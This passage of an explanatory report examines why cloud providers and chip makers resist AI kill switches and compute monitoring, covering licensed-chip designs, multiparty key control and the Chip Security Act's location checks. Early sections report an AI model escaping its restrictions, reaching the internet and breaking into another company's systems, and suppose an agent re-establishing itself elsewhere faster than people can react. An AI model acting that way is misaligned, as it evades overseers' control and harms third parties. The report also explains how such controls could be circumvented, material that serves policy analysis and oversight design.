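# Why Cloud Providers and Chip Makers Resist AI Kill Switches and Compute Monitoring

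## What kill-switch and monitoring agreements ask of cloud providers and chip makers

An AI kill switch lets someone other than the user disable a chip, a rented server or an AI model. Compute monitoring means collecting information on where AI chips are, who uses them or what they are used to run. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Governments and researchers have proposed both kill switches and monitoring. Many of the proposals would apply to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, which design and sell the chips, and to cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power from their data centers. The companies object that these measures would expose them to lawsuits, erode their customers' trust and conflict with how they earn money.

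Kill-switch and monitoring proposals focus on these companies because the most advanced models need tens of thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, and few firms own anything on that scale. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares a cloud provider to a bank. Banks already have to check who their customers are, keep records and stop illicit payments by law, and the paper proposes that cloud providers do much the same for the small number of customers who train or run the most capable models. Interest in the off switch rose in 2026, when AI agents (programs that use a model to take actions on their own) began escaping from test environments. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had bypassed its restrictions, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company (IT Brew, *Why an AI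 'kill switch' is complicated*).

### Who controls a running model

Suppose a developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others, rents 5,000 chips from a cloud provider to run a chatbot. The cloud provider bought the chips from a chip maker and keeps them in a building run by a separate data center operator. A hospital group pays the developer for access and has connected the chatbot to its records system. This arrangement is ordinary. Proposals for cloud providers to identify their customers concern the developer, not the hospital group, which is the developer's customer.

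The hospital decides what the chatbot may access, and can withdraw its passwords or disconnect it from the records. The developer controls the model and who may use it, so it can block the hospital's account or stop serving the model altogether. The cloud provider controls the machines and can revoke the developer's access to them. It meters their use closely for billing, but does not normally look at the code and data that the developer runs. The data center operator controls the doors, power, cooling and cables. The chip maker supplied the hardware and ordinarily has no part in running it after the sale.

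Several switches are possible, and each has a different owner and causes a different amount of collateral damage. This is the main point of *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Blocking one account affects the hospital, while cutting power to the building affects every tenant in it, most of whom have nothing to do with the incident.

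*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), sets out six escalating options, from monitoring to disconnection from the electrical grid, and explains how each can fail. Revoking an agent's credentials fails if the agent has created other credentials that no human knows about. Stopping the model fails if copies are running on machines outside the developer's control. If the developer licenses its model to a software firm that runs a modified copy on chips it rents itself, the developer can't shut that copy down, but the cloud provider still can. Disconnecting data centers from the grid may not shut them down, since backup power kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection, and the white paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. A footnote adds an important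 caveat that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

A cloud provider's power to suspend an ordinary rental account is already a kill switch in the sense defined above. The dispute is over who may order the provider to use it, and on what evidence.

### The four demands

The lightest demand is to locate chips. A cloud provider knows where its own data centers are, and a chip maker knows whom it sold to. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners of very large clusters (above 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast networking) to report the clusters' existence and location. Neither a report like this nor a sales record establishes where a chip is a year later. To establish that, a company would have to add either a register of resales and transfers or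 location verification, which checks that a chip is in or near the place its owner says it is. For the 5,000 chips in the example, a successful check would confirm the building but would not show who rents them.

Customer identification, which banks call "know your customer", is a smaller step than it sounds. Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already collect names, billing addresses, card and bank details, tax numbers and the internet addresses from which people log in. A determined customer can fake much of this, so providers would also have to check it. For the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, the researchers suggest the vetting that banks reserve for risky clients, including finding out who ultimately owns the company. An established developer should pass easily, but a shell company fronting for someone else would take more work to vet.

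The next demand concerns the workload, the computation a customer runs on rented machines, and it has two parts. One is to report the size and general type of the work. A provider can fairly easily bound the size from billing records by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the time the customer had them, and the share of peak speed that such work usually achieves. The 2023 order set its reporting threshold for training a model at 10²⁶ operations, which Heim and colleagues translate into about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak. That looks high, since an H100 can manage roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and at that speed the same calculation gives about 38,000 chips. On either figure, the 5,000 chips in the example could not reach the threshold in 90 days, and the provider can establish that without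 looking at anything the developer runs.

Identifying the type of workload is harder. Training a large model and serving one leave different traces in power draw and network traffic, and in one study, software trained on such traces classified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers had generated most of those workloads themselves, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

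Providers would also have to check which model is running, what data went into it, and whether the developer ran a required safety test. This would require a kind of access they have deliberately avoided having. Providers promise not to access customer data without permission, except to keep the machines healthy or when the law compels them. "Confidential computing" might offer a way around this by using a sealed area inside the chip, so that a customer can prove one fact about a workload without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 has the hardware for this, but as of 2024 the technique had not been fully validated for such checks in real data centers.

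Disabling chips or service is the heaviest demand, and it divides the two industries sharply. Cloud providers revoke accounts all the time, and Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible. In 2024, however, providers could not pick out one dangerous model among a developer's workloads without seeing the code or data. In the example, the provider can cut off the developer, but the hospital then loses its chatbot and the developer's other customers lose service too. The missing pieces are therefore mostly institutional: rules on when a cutoff is due, a channel to the regulator, and an appeals process.

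A chip maker would have to change its chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that would run only with a valid authorization, so withholding the authorization would stop it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Nvidia has refused to build a kill switch into its chips.

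### Four ways of imposing a demand

A demand can take the form of a voluntary pledge, a contract term, a condition of an export license or a statute, and the consequences of refusing depend on which form it takes.

A company that breaks a pledge damages its reputation and perhaps loses some goodwill in government. The agreements that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 to let the US Commerce Department test their new models early are among the firmer pledges, though how voluntary they were is debatable. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* considers them in light of the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and finds it unsurprising that other companies preferred to sign.

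A contract term binds only the parties, but one of them can enforce it. Cloud providers could write AI safety conditions into their terms of service now. Chip makers can use contracts too, though a notable recent example had a commercial purpose. In 2026 Nvidia began guaranteeing minimum revenue to some neoclouds, smaller cloud providers whose main business is renting out AI chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia told some of these partners to lease its chips only to customers Nvidia had approved, and that some operators objected, arguing that they should choose their own customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* repeats that account and includes Nvidia's denial that it had paused the program. If the report is right, a chip maker with a business reason to do so can influence who uses its chips long after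 it sells them.

An export license is government permission to sell controlled technology abroad or to give foreigners access to it, and the government can attach conditions. These conditions need no new legislation, but they cover only dealings that involve foreigners. Export controls can still have wide effects at home. In June 2026 the US government used an export control order, rather than a license condition, to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

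A statute binds every company in its scope, including rivals, and can include both fines and a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The American shutdown measures of 2026 are still only proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order throttling or a full shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day, as James reported in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026). California's plan is at an earlier stage. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations the state published in November, which would let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Courts would review the order after it took effect. But California has no such power today, and the recommendations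 bind nobody until the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The duties would fall first on developers. They would have to coordinate their containment plans with cloud providers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

A search on December 4, 2026 found no agreement in which a cloud provider or chip maker gives a government or another outside party the power to cut off compute. One search can't rule out such a term, especially since many commercial contracts are confidential. The closest public documents cover other subjects. The May agreements are about testing models. The November 2026 declaration under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, is an accord between governments, and Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes commitments to protect sensitive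 AI technology from theft and illicit transfer.

### The three objections

The cloud provider in the example could face three kinds of legal claim. If it cuts off the developer on a false alarm, the developer may sue for lost revenue and the hospital for the disruption. If it has a warning and a switch but does nothing while the chatbot attacks other companies, the victims may sue it for failing to act. If it hands usage records to a regulator, the developer may sue over the disclosure of confidential data. Using the switch risks the first claim, and not using it risks the second. A company with no switch can answer both by saying that it could not have cut anyone off or stopped the attack. That gives a chip maker a legal reason to leave the switch out, whatever it thinks of the safety case. Developers already face suits of the second kind. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November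 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Whether a similar claim could succeed against the company that rented out the machines is a separate question. For any given proposal, it helps to check whether it protects a company that obeys an order in good faith and whether anyone has sued.

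Providers' concern about customer trust is that customers fear being watched or switched off. Both fears have precedents. Heim and colleagues, who favor oversight, note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They concede that such access could make providers in countries with oversight regimes less competitive. The June 2026 order cut off British users of Anthropic's models without warning. But customers often complain and stay, so better evidence would be customers who left, delayed a purchase or paid more for a supplier outside the relevant government's reach.

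The business objections are lost sales, compliance costs, and competition from rivals not bound by the same rule. The researchers reasonably argue that compliance costs should be modest, because their scheme would cover only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That argument is weaker against lost sales, since a few customers of that size can provide much of a neocloud's income. Some providers have also invested in the developers they would have to police, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Nvidia has a similar conflict because it guarantees some neoclouds' revenue and now takes a share of their rental income above the guaranteed minimum, so a cutoff that leaves chips idle could cost it money too. The strength of the objection about rivals depends most on how a government imposes the demand. A pledge binds only the companies that make it,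 while a national statute also binds domestic competitors but leaves foreign ones free to take the business.

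## Nvidia's refusal to build a kill switch into its chips

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within US limits on AI exports to China. A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator said it was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration lifted the block it had imposed on H20 sales in April (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

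The regulator offered little evidence, and none of it shows that the H20 contains a kill switch. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking features on exported chips (the Chip Security Act was then before Congress). It also cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

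The idea probably came from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank behind the chip-licensing proposal mentioned earlier. CNAS argued that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the features that such controls would need, but estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work to make the technology secure enough.

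Nvidia denied Beijing's allegation the same day. By August 6, when GamingOnLinux covered the story in *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., had also published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," answering both Beijing and the policymakers who wanted to require such features.

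### Reber's objections

Reber objects mainly on security grounds. Anyone who gained access to a remote kill switch could use it to disable chips, so he calls it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." He argues that good security layers several defenses so that no single failure can bring down a system, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure. He adds that governments and companies used to agree that vulnerabilities should be removed, and that both worked quickly to fix the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in computer processors.

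Reber then lists where Nvidia's chips are used: CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems, self-driving cars and casino machines. If one switch covered all of these, an attacker or a mistaken official could do enormous damage. This is a good argument against a universal switch, but CNAS didn't propose one. It proposed controls mainly for the data center chips that US export rules already cover, and perhaps limited ones for consumer chips if those rules expanded. Most of the machines on Reber's list would probably be unaffected. His argument still partly applies because hospitals also depend on data centers, so the hospital in the earlier example could lose its chatbot even if its scanners kept running.

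Reber also warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology." His post doesn't mention China, but the summons illustrated his point. Chinese officials had turned an American policy proposal into a security complaint against a chip already on sale.

Finally, Reber rejects the comparison between a kill switch and the smartphone features that let owners locate a lost phone or wipe it remotely. Those features, he says, are optional software that the owner controls. Nvidia itself offers software for diagnostics and performance monitoring, with the customer's knowledge and consent. He likens a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

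The phone comparison exposes an ambiguity in Reber's post. Early on, he objects to controls that can disable chips "without user knowledge and consent," but by the end he objects to any hardwired switch "beyond user control." A buyer who signs a contract for a chip with a disclosed switch has knowingly agreed to it, so only the later objection applies, because the buyer still can't overrule whoever controls the switch.

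### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical evidence is the Clipper chip, a phone encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted calls strongly but gave police a way to decrypt them, under an arrangement called key escrow. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies held the means to reconstruct it. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a later retrospective on the project, explains that the two chips in a call first agreed on a temporary key for that conversation. They then exchanged blocks of data, each containing a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the sending chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority could record the call, get the permanent key from the agencies, use it to recover the temporary key, and then decrypt the conversation.

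In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. The receiving chip checked that the block of data was genuine, but the check relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate fake blocks until one passed. The call would go through with full encryption, and the police would recover nothing useful. Blaze had tested a prototype card from a related system called Tessera. In an article archived by EFF, a digital rights group, an AT&T spokesman insisted that Clipper was different because its users couldn't get at the block.

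Reber says the flaws "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software," which is a loose account of what Blaze found. Blaze said the flaw would let two people keep the police out of their coded conversation, but would not let an outsider break into one (The New York Times, 1994). The episode is therefore weak evidence that hackers would seize control of a kill switch, and much better evidence that determined users would find a way around one. Reber is right that Clipper's central store of keys, which a thief might have wanted, was a vulnerability, but Blaze demonstrated a different one.

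Clipper's commercial history supports Reber's argument more. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied to Blaze that the technology met its basic design goal and that its use was strictly voluntary. Most buyers chose not to use it. They could get strong encryption elsewhere without police access, and the government kept Clipper's algorithm secret, so independent cryptographers couldn't check it. Industry executives also worried that Washington would later make the technology mandatory for private companies or exported devices. The project had ended by 1996.

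The government announced Clipper's back door, explained who would hold the keys and presented police access as a benefit, but customers still didn't want it. This is evidence that disclosure alone wouldn't make a kill switch acceptable.

### A chip that needs a license to run

The CNAS design would put a hardened security module in each data center chip, rather than a remote off button. The module would check that the chip's built-in software was genuine and up to date, and that the chip had a current operating license, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. CNAS compares this to the product license that unlocks commercial software.

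*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a scheme into a license, a meter and a throttle. The license authorizes a fixed amount of work. The meter measures that work, perhaps by counting the ticks of the chip's internal clock, and the throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. To prevent forgery, the issuer signs each license with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. Each license also names a particular chip and carries a serial number, so an owner can't copy it to other chips or use it twice.

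*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to throttle an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance rather than stop it completely. A service that could answer 1,000 questions a minute would then answer about 10, which would be almost as bad as a shutdown for a hospital relying on it.

CNAS's later paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) distinguished licensing from a kill switch. It said that licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and that it didn't advocate one. It also named Clipper as a design to avoid. The distinction is partly fair, because an issuer couldn't stop a chip halfway through a licensed period and customers would know in advance when each license ran out. But the issuer could decline to renew, so a license is still a kill switch,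 with a delay that depends on how long each license lasts.

Reber's complaint about secrecy doesn't apply to this design, because the license could be in the sales contract and the buyer would deal with it at each renewal. His complaint about control still applies, and the buyer's consent is a weaker answer to it than it appears. If the law required every chip to have a license, buyers would have no alternative. The hospital whose chatbot runs on rented chips wouldn't have signed the chip maker's contract.

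Reber was also writing only for Nvidia, and the rest of the industry has been less strict about controls that the owner can't override. Intel has sold a product called Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of chips they already own. CNAS reports that some firms' licenses allow them to deactivate chip features remotely, and it lists AMD and Intel among the companies whose chips have much of the necessary hardware. This shows that customers will accept a hardware license when the terms are clear and they get something for it, though it doesn't commit AMD or Intel to a view on kill switches for governments. A data center without an operating license could also lose nearly all of its chips' functions, while an Intel customer who doesn't pay only goes without an extra feature.

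### What a hacker could do with the key

The security objection depends heavily on how the switch works. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents the most detailed design so far. Thousands of small security circuits would be scattered across each chip, each handling a simple but essential operation, such as routing data. When the chip powers on, every circuit starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the license issuer, who signs a license valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

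Petrie estimates that each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would use 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The number of circuits is high so that an owner trying to defeat the control would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

A hacker who stole the signing key for an ordinary remote off switch could send the off command to every chip at once, which is the disaster Reber describes. With Petrie's licenses, a hacker who stole the issuer's key could only forge permission to run. Chips that should have stopped would keep running, so the control would fail as a safety measure, but no legitimate customer would lose service.

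To turn chips off, an attacker would have to prevent valid licenses from arriving. They could do this by destroying every copy of the key or by cutting communications for longer than the current licenses last. Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licenses for days at a time, so that operators can restore contact by satellite or carry licenses in on a storage device. However, every circuit resets to zero when the chip loses power, so a data center that had a power cut during a communications outage couldn't restart its chips until new licenses got through.

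A fault in the circuits themselves is a harder problem. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could block legitimate use and argues that chip designers already manage this risk with other components. That may be true, but a flaw here would be unusually harmful because Nvidia can't patch a circuit in a chip it has already sold. Petrie would also hardwire the issuer's public key into the chip, so a stolen key would be difficult to replace. As a partial remedy, he proposes using different keys for different batches. The design fits Reber's phrase "a permanent flaw" quite well, though not his picture of hackers with an off button. Some operators would also worry that each chip must send out roughly 10 kilobytes of data to get its licenses, since the most secure data centers try to let nothing out.

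Customers already trust Nvidia to protect a secret like the one a kill switch would need. Ansari notes that the H100 checks for signed firmware when it starts up, using keys fixed in the chip during manufacture. Someone who stole Nvidia's signing key could presumably load malicious firmware onto chips they could access, and might be able to disable them that way. A kill switch would add another secret to protect, increasing a kind of risk that Nvidia already has.

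### Requiring several parties to agree

One response is to divide the authority so that no company or government can issue or withhold licenses alone. The later CNAS paper suggests that licenses could require agreement from several parties, including governments and companies, and Petrie suggests splitting the signing key among independent holders. Dividing authority helps, but it involves a trade-off that the proposals don't fully explain.

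Suppose five holders each have a key. If renewing a license takes three signatures, a thief needs three keys to forge one. Stopping the chips also takes three refusals, because two would still leave three holders to sign. Requiring more signatures would make licenses harder to forge, but fewer refusals would then be enough to stop the chips.

| Signatures needed to renew | Keys a thief must steal to forge a license | Holders who must refuse, or go offline, to stop the chips |
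|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If m of n key holders must sign, a forger needs m keys and a shutdown needs n − m + 1 refusals. These numbers add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. Requiring everyone to sign makes forgery as hard as possible, but it also lets any one holder shut down the chips, whether out of malice or because of a power outage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes multiparty control as "akin to distributing a veto." *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes the opposite option, in which a license from any one of a set of governments is enough. It also suggests that chips could always be allowed a basic set of safe functions, which would reduce the effect of a refusal.

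A buyer who fears being cut off by the U.S. government should want the single-signature version, with at least one key held by a friendlier party. That version is nearly useless to the U.S. government because it couldn't enforce an export rule if another government kept renewing the licenses. More cryptography won't resolve this conflict, because the two sides want opposite things from the switch. Ansari adds that many states would find it unacceptable for one party to be able to disable their chips remotely, and that designers have only sketched how to share that power.

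The technology isn't ready either. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing more research, and multiparty control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype. Nobody has settled who should hold the keys or what happens when a key holder doesn't reply.

### ASML's machines

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, may be a better precedent than Clipper. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and its customer TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had ways to disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. If the report is right, TSMC buys equipment for one of the world's most valuable factories even though the supplier can help switch it off.

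But ASML has advantages that Nvidia can't easily copy. ASML sells a small number of very expensive machines to a few customers that it knows well and continues to support after the sale. Nvidia's chips are far more numerous, and they pass through resellers and cloud providers. More importantly, TSMC and ASML would presumably both want the machines disabled in an invasion, whereas the controls that CNAS proposed are partly meant for use against a chip's owner, for instance one who obtained the chip illegally. ASML's case suggests that a customer can accept a remote switch when it shares the supplier's reasons for using it, but is much weaker evidence about customers who expect the switch to be used against them.

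### The Chinese market

Nvidia had a lot of money at stake in the dispute. It sold $17.1 billion worth of products to China, including Hong Kong, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, about 13 percent of its revenue. When the US lifted its block in July, the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s there, according to Tang.

The summons carried only minor penalties, with a maximum company fine of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), according to Geopolitechs. The greater danger was that it might lead to a formal cybersecurity review like the one Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had faced. The Chinese regulator opened that review on March 31, 2023, and failed Micron on May 21. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them too.

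Nvidia lost almost all of its H20 sales without failing a review. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government-related work. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, most of them made before the US block, and about $50 million in the quarter from August to October, after the US had lifted the block.

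Beijing had reasons besides fear of a kill switch to discourage purchases, so the collapse should not be attributed to that fear alone. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned about back doors in foreign technology and recommended domestic chips for sensitive work. Geopolitechs describes growing Chinese skepticism about the H20 after US officials publicly dismissed it as a fourth-tier product and said that selling it would hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. The back door allegation would also have been useful to a regulator that wanted to help Huawei, even if the regulator did not believe it.

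Even so, the episode shows why Nvidia's refusal makes commercial sense. If an American company or agency controlled the kill switch, disclosing it would have confirmed the regulator's suspicions without reassuring Chinese buyers.

Chip makers could also benefit commercially from building in the controls. The think tank CNAS proposed that the US Commerce Department reward those that did, for example by promising not to extend export restrictions to new countries or by approving more sales to low-risk customers in China. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip maker could use the same controls to enforce its own terms of sale, such as Nvidia's ban on using gaming chips in data centers. These incentives might work for exports to countries that trust the US government more than China does. They are weaker for sales to China, because the Chinese government could forbid a sale over the same feature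 that led the US government to allow it.

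## The Chip Security Act and chip location checks

Congress was already considering the Chip Security Act when China's regulator summoned Nvidia over American plans to track chips. The bill would make companies that sell advanced AI chips abroad check whether smugglers have diverted the chips, chiefly to China. It would require much less than CNAS's proposal for licensed chips, because a chip that failed a location check would keep running. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defense act, but Congress had not yet passed that act.

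### What the bill requires

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 3447 on May 15, 2025. The official record lists seven cosponsors from both parties (US House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate companion, S. 1705.

The House bill as introduced covers chips and computers listed under four US export control codes (3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090 and 4A003.z), including the most advanced data center chips. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on each of these products before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. License holders would have to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

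The introduced bill also gave the department a year to study stronger controls, including ways to verify workloads and "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The department would have to require any controls it judged appropriate within two years of finishing the study.

Two later texts changed much of this. The first is the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision dated July 15, 2025. The second is the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version that Huizenga filed for the defense act on June 28, 2026.

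| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress at 210 days and draft rules at 270 |
| Methods it names | None | On-site audits, certification by a US-headquartered company, timed signals to the chip | Much the same, and they may vary by region and company |
| Reporting | Credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | The final rule may require a report when a check can't rule out diversion |
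| Study of workload checks and of changing how smuggled chips work | Yes | Removed | Absent |
| Clause on kill switches | None | Yes | Yes |

The introduced bill required verification of a chip's location. The June amendment instead requires reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern." An exporter might satisfy that by having an inspector count the chips once a quarter, without installing tracking software. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged," but the amendment doesn't require tagging.

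The Act also exempts chips inside the United States, chips not designed or marketed for AI data centers, and companies that only manufacture chips to another firm's design. The Commerce Department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and its other export powers couldn't solve the problem. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

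### The bill's progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42–0. The committee vote did not pass the bill through the House, and a June 2026 copy of the legislative tracker wtfvote.us's page *Chip Security Act* still listed that vote as the latest action.

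In June, Huizenga filed an amendment to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. By November, the Senate's version of the defense act contained the Chip Security Act and two other export bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Negotiators still had to reconcile the Senate and House versions.

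On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. Eastland reports this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the three bills had changed very little. Nobody had yet published the final package, so its wording could still differ from Huizenga's amendment. The bill's chances were nevertheless much better than they had been in the spring, and better than those of the Gain AI Act, another chip bill, which Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove from the previous year's defense act.

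### How a delay-based check works

The timed signal has caused more argument than any other method in the bill. Engineers call it delay-based location verification, and it relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a private cryptographic key unique to that chip and sends back the result.
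3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and that nobody recorded it in advance.
4. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the signal had about 10 milliseconds to travel each way. Light travels about 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber, which puts the chip within about 2,000 kilometers of the server. Through air or space, light travels about 300,000 kilometers a second, which raises the limit to about 3,000 kilometers. The larger limit is safer to use against a smuggler, who might send part of the signal by radio.

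A 20-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that a chip is within 3,000 kilometers, but it can't show that the chip is outside China, because Shenzhen and Guangzhou are also within that distance. A 5-millisecond reply could, because it limits the distance to 750 kilometers. It still wouldn't show whether the chip was in Singapore or Malaysia, but an inspector looking for chips smuggled to China may not need to know that.

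Real networks are slower than these figures assume. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that cables rarely run straight and routers often give test signals low priority, so the measured time makes a chip seem farther away than it is. The paper treats a timing result as an alibi, which can rule out locations but can't pinpoint the machine. A smuggler can add delay but can't make a reply arrive sooner than physics allows, so a quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy.

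Using more servers, placed closer to the chip, can narrow down its location. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues also describe comparing each delay with past measurements to find the most probable location. This can be more precise, but it loses the physical guarantee, since a smuggler could distort the estimate by adding delay to some replies. The researchers conclude that network timing isn't sufficient by itself.

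Supporters often say that the method can place a chip within about 50 miles. That is possible only if a server is very close to the chip, because a signal traveling at the speed of light covers 50 miles and back in roughly half a millisecond. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore proposes putting landmark servers in or near the major data center hubs.

The equipment appears to be cheap. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimate that the network would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year altogether. They estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The researchers favor the idea, but even if the actual costs were several times higher, they would still be small next to Nvidia's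 revenue.

### What a location doesn't show

Even a successful location check doesn't show who is using a chip or what they are running. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes the bill, gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. The chip would pass the check in either case. The bill would therefore do little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, a practice that a separate Commerce Department rule addressed in November 2026.

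A chip that doesn't respond to a location check might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off or in an "air-gapped" data center, which has no outside network connection for security reasons. Somebody has to find out which, so the June 2026 amendment gives companies reasonable time to verify or repair a failed check before they have to report it.

Physical inspections can cover air-gapped sites, but replica servers may fool inspectors. In March 2026 US prosecutors described a scheme in which an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, some of which went on to China. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), the prosecutors also alleged that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. An inspector counting boxes might miss a replica, but the replica couldn't sign a challenge without the real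 chip's key. If the allegations are true, they are a good argument for combining timed signals with inspections rather than letting each exporter choose the easiest method, which would leave that weakness in place.

### Whether the technology is ready

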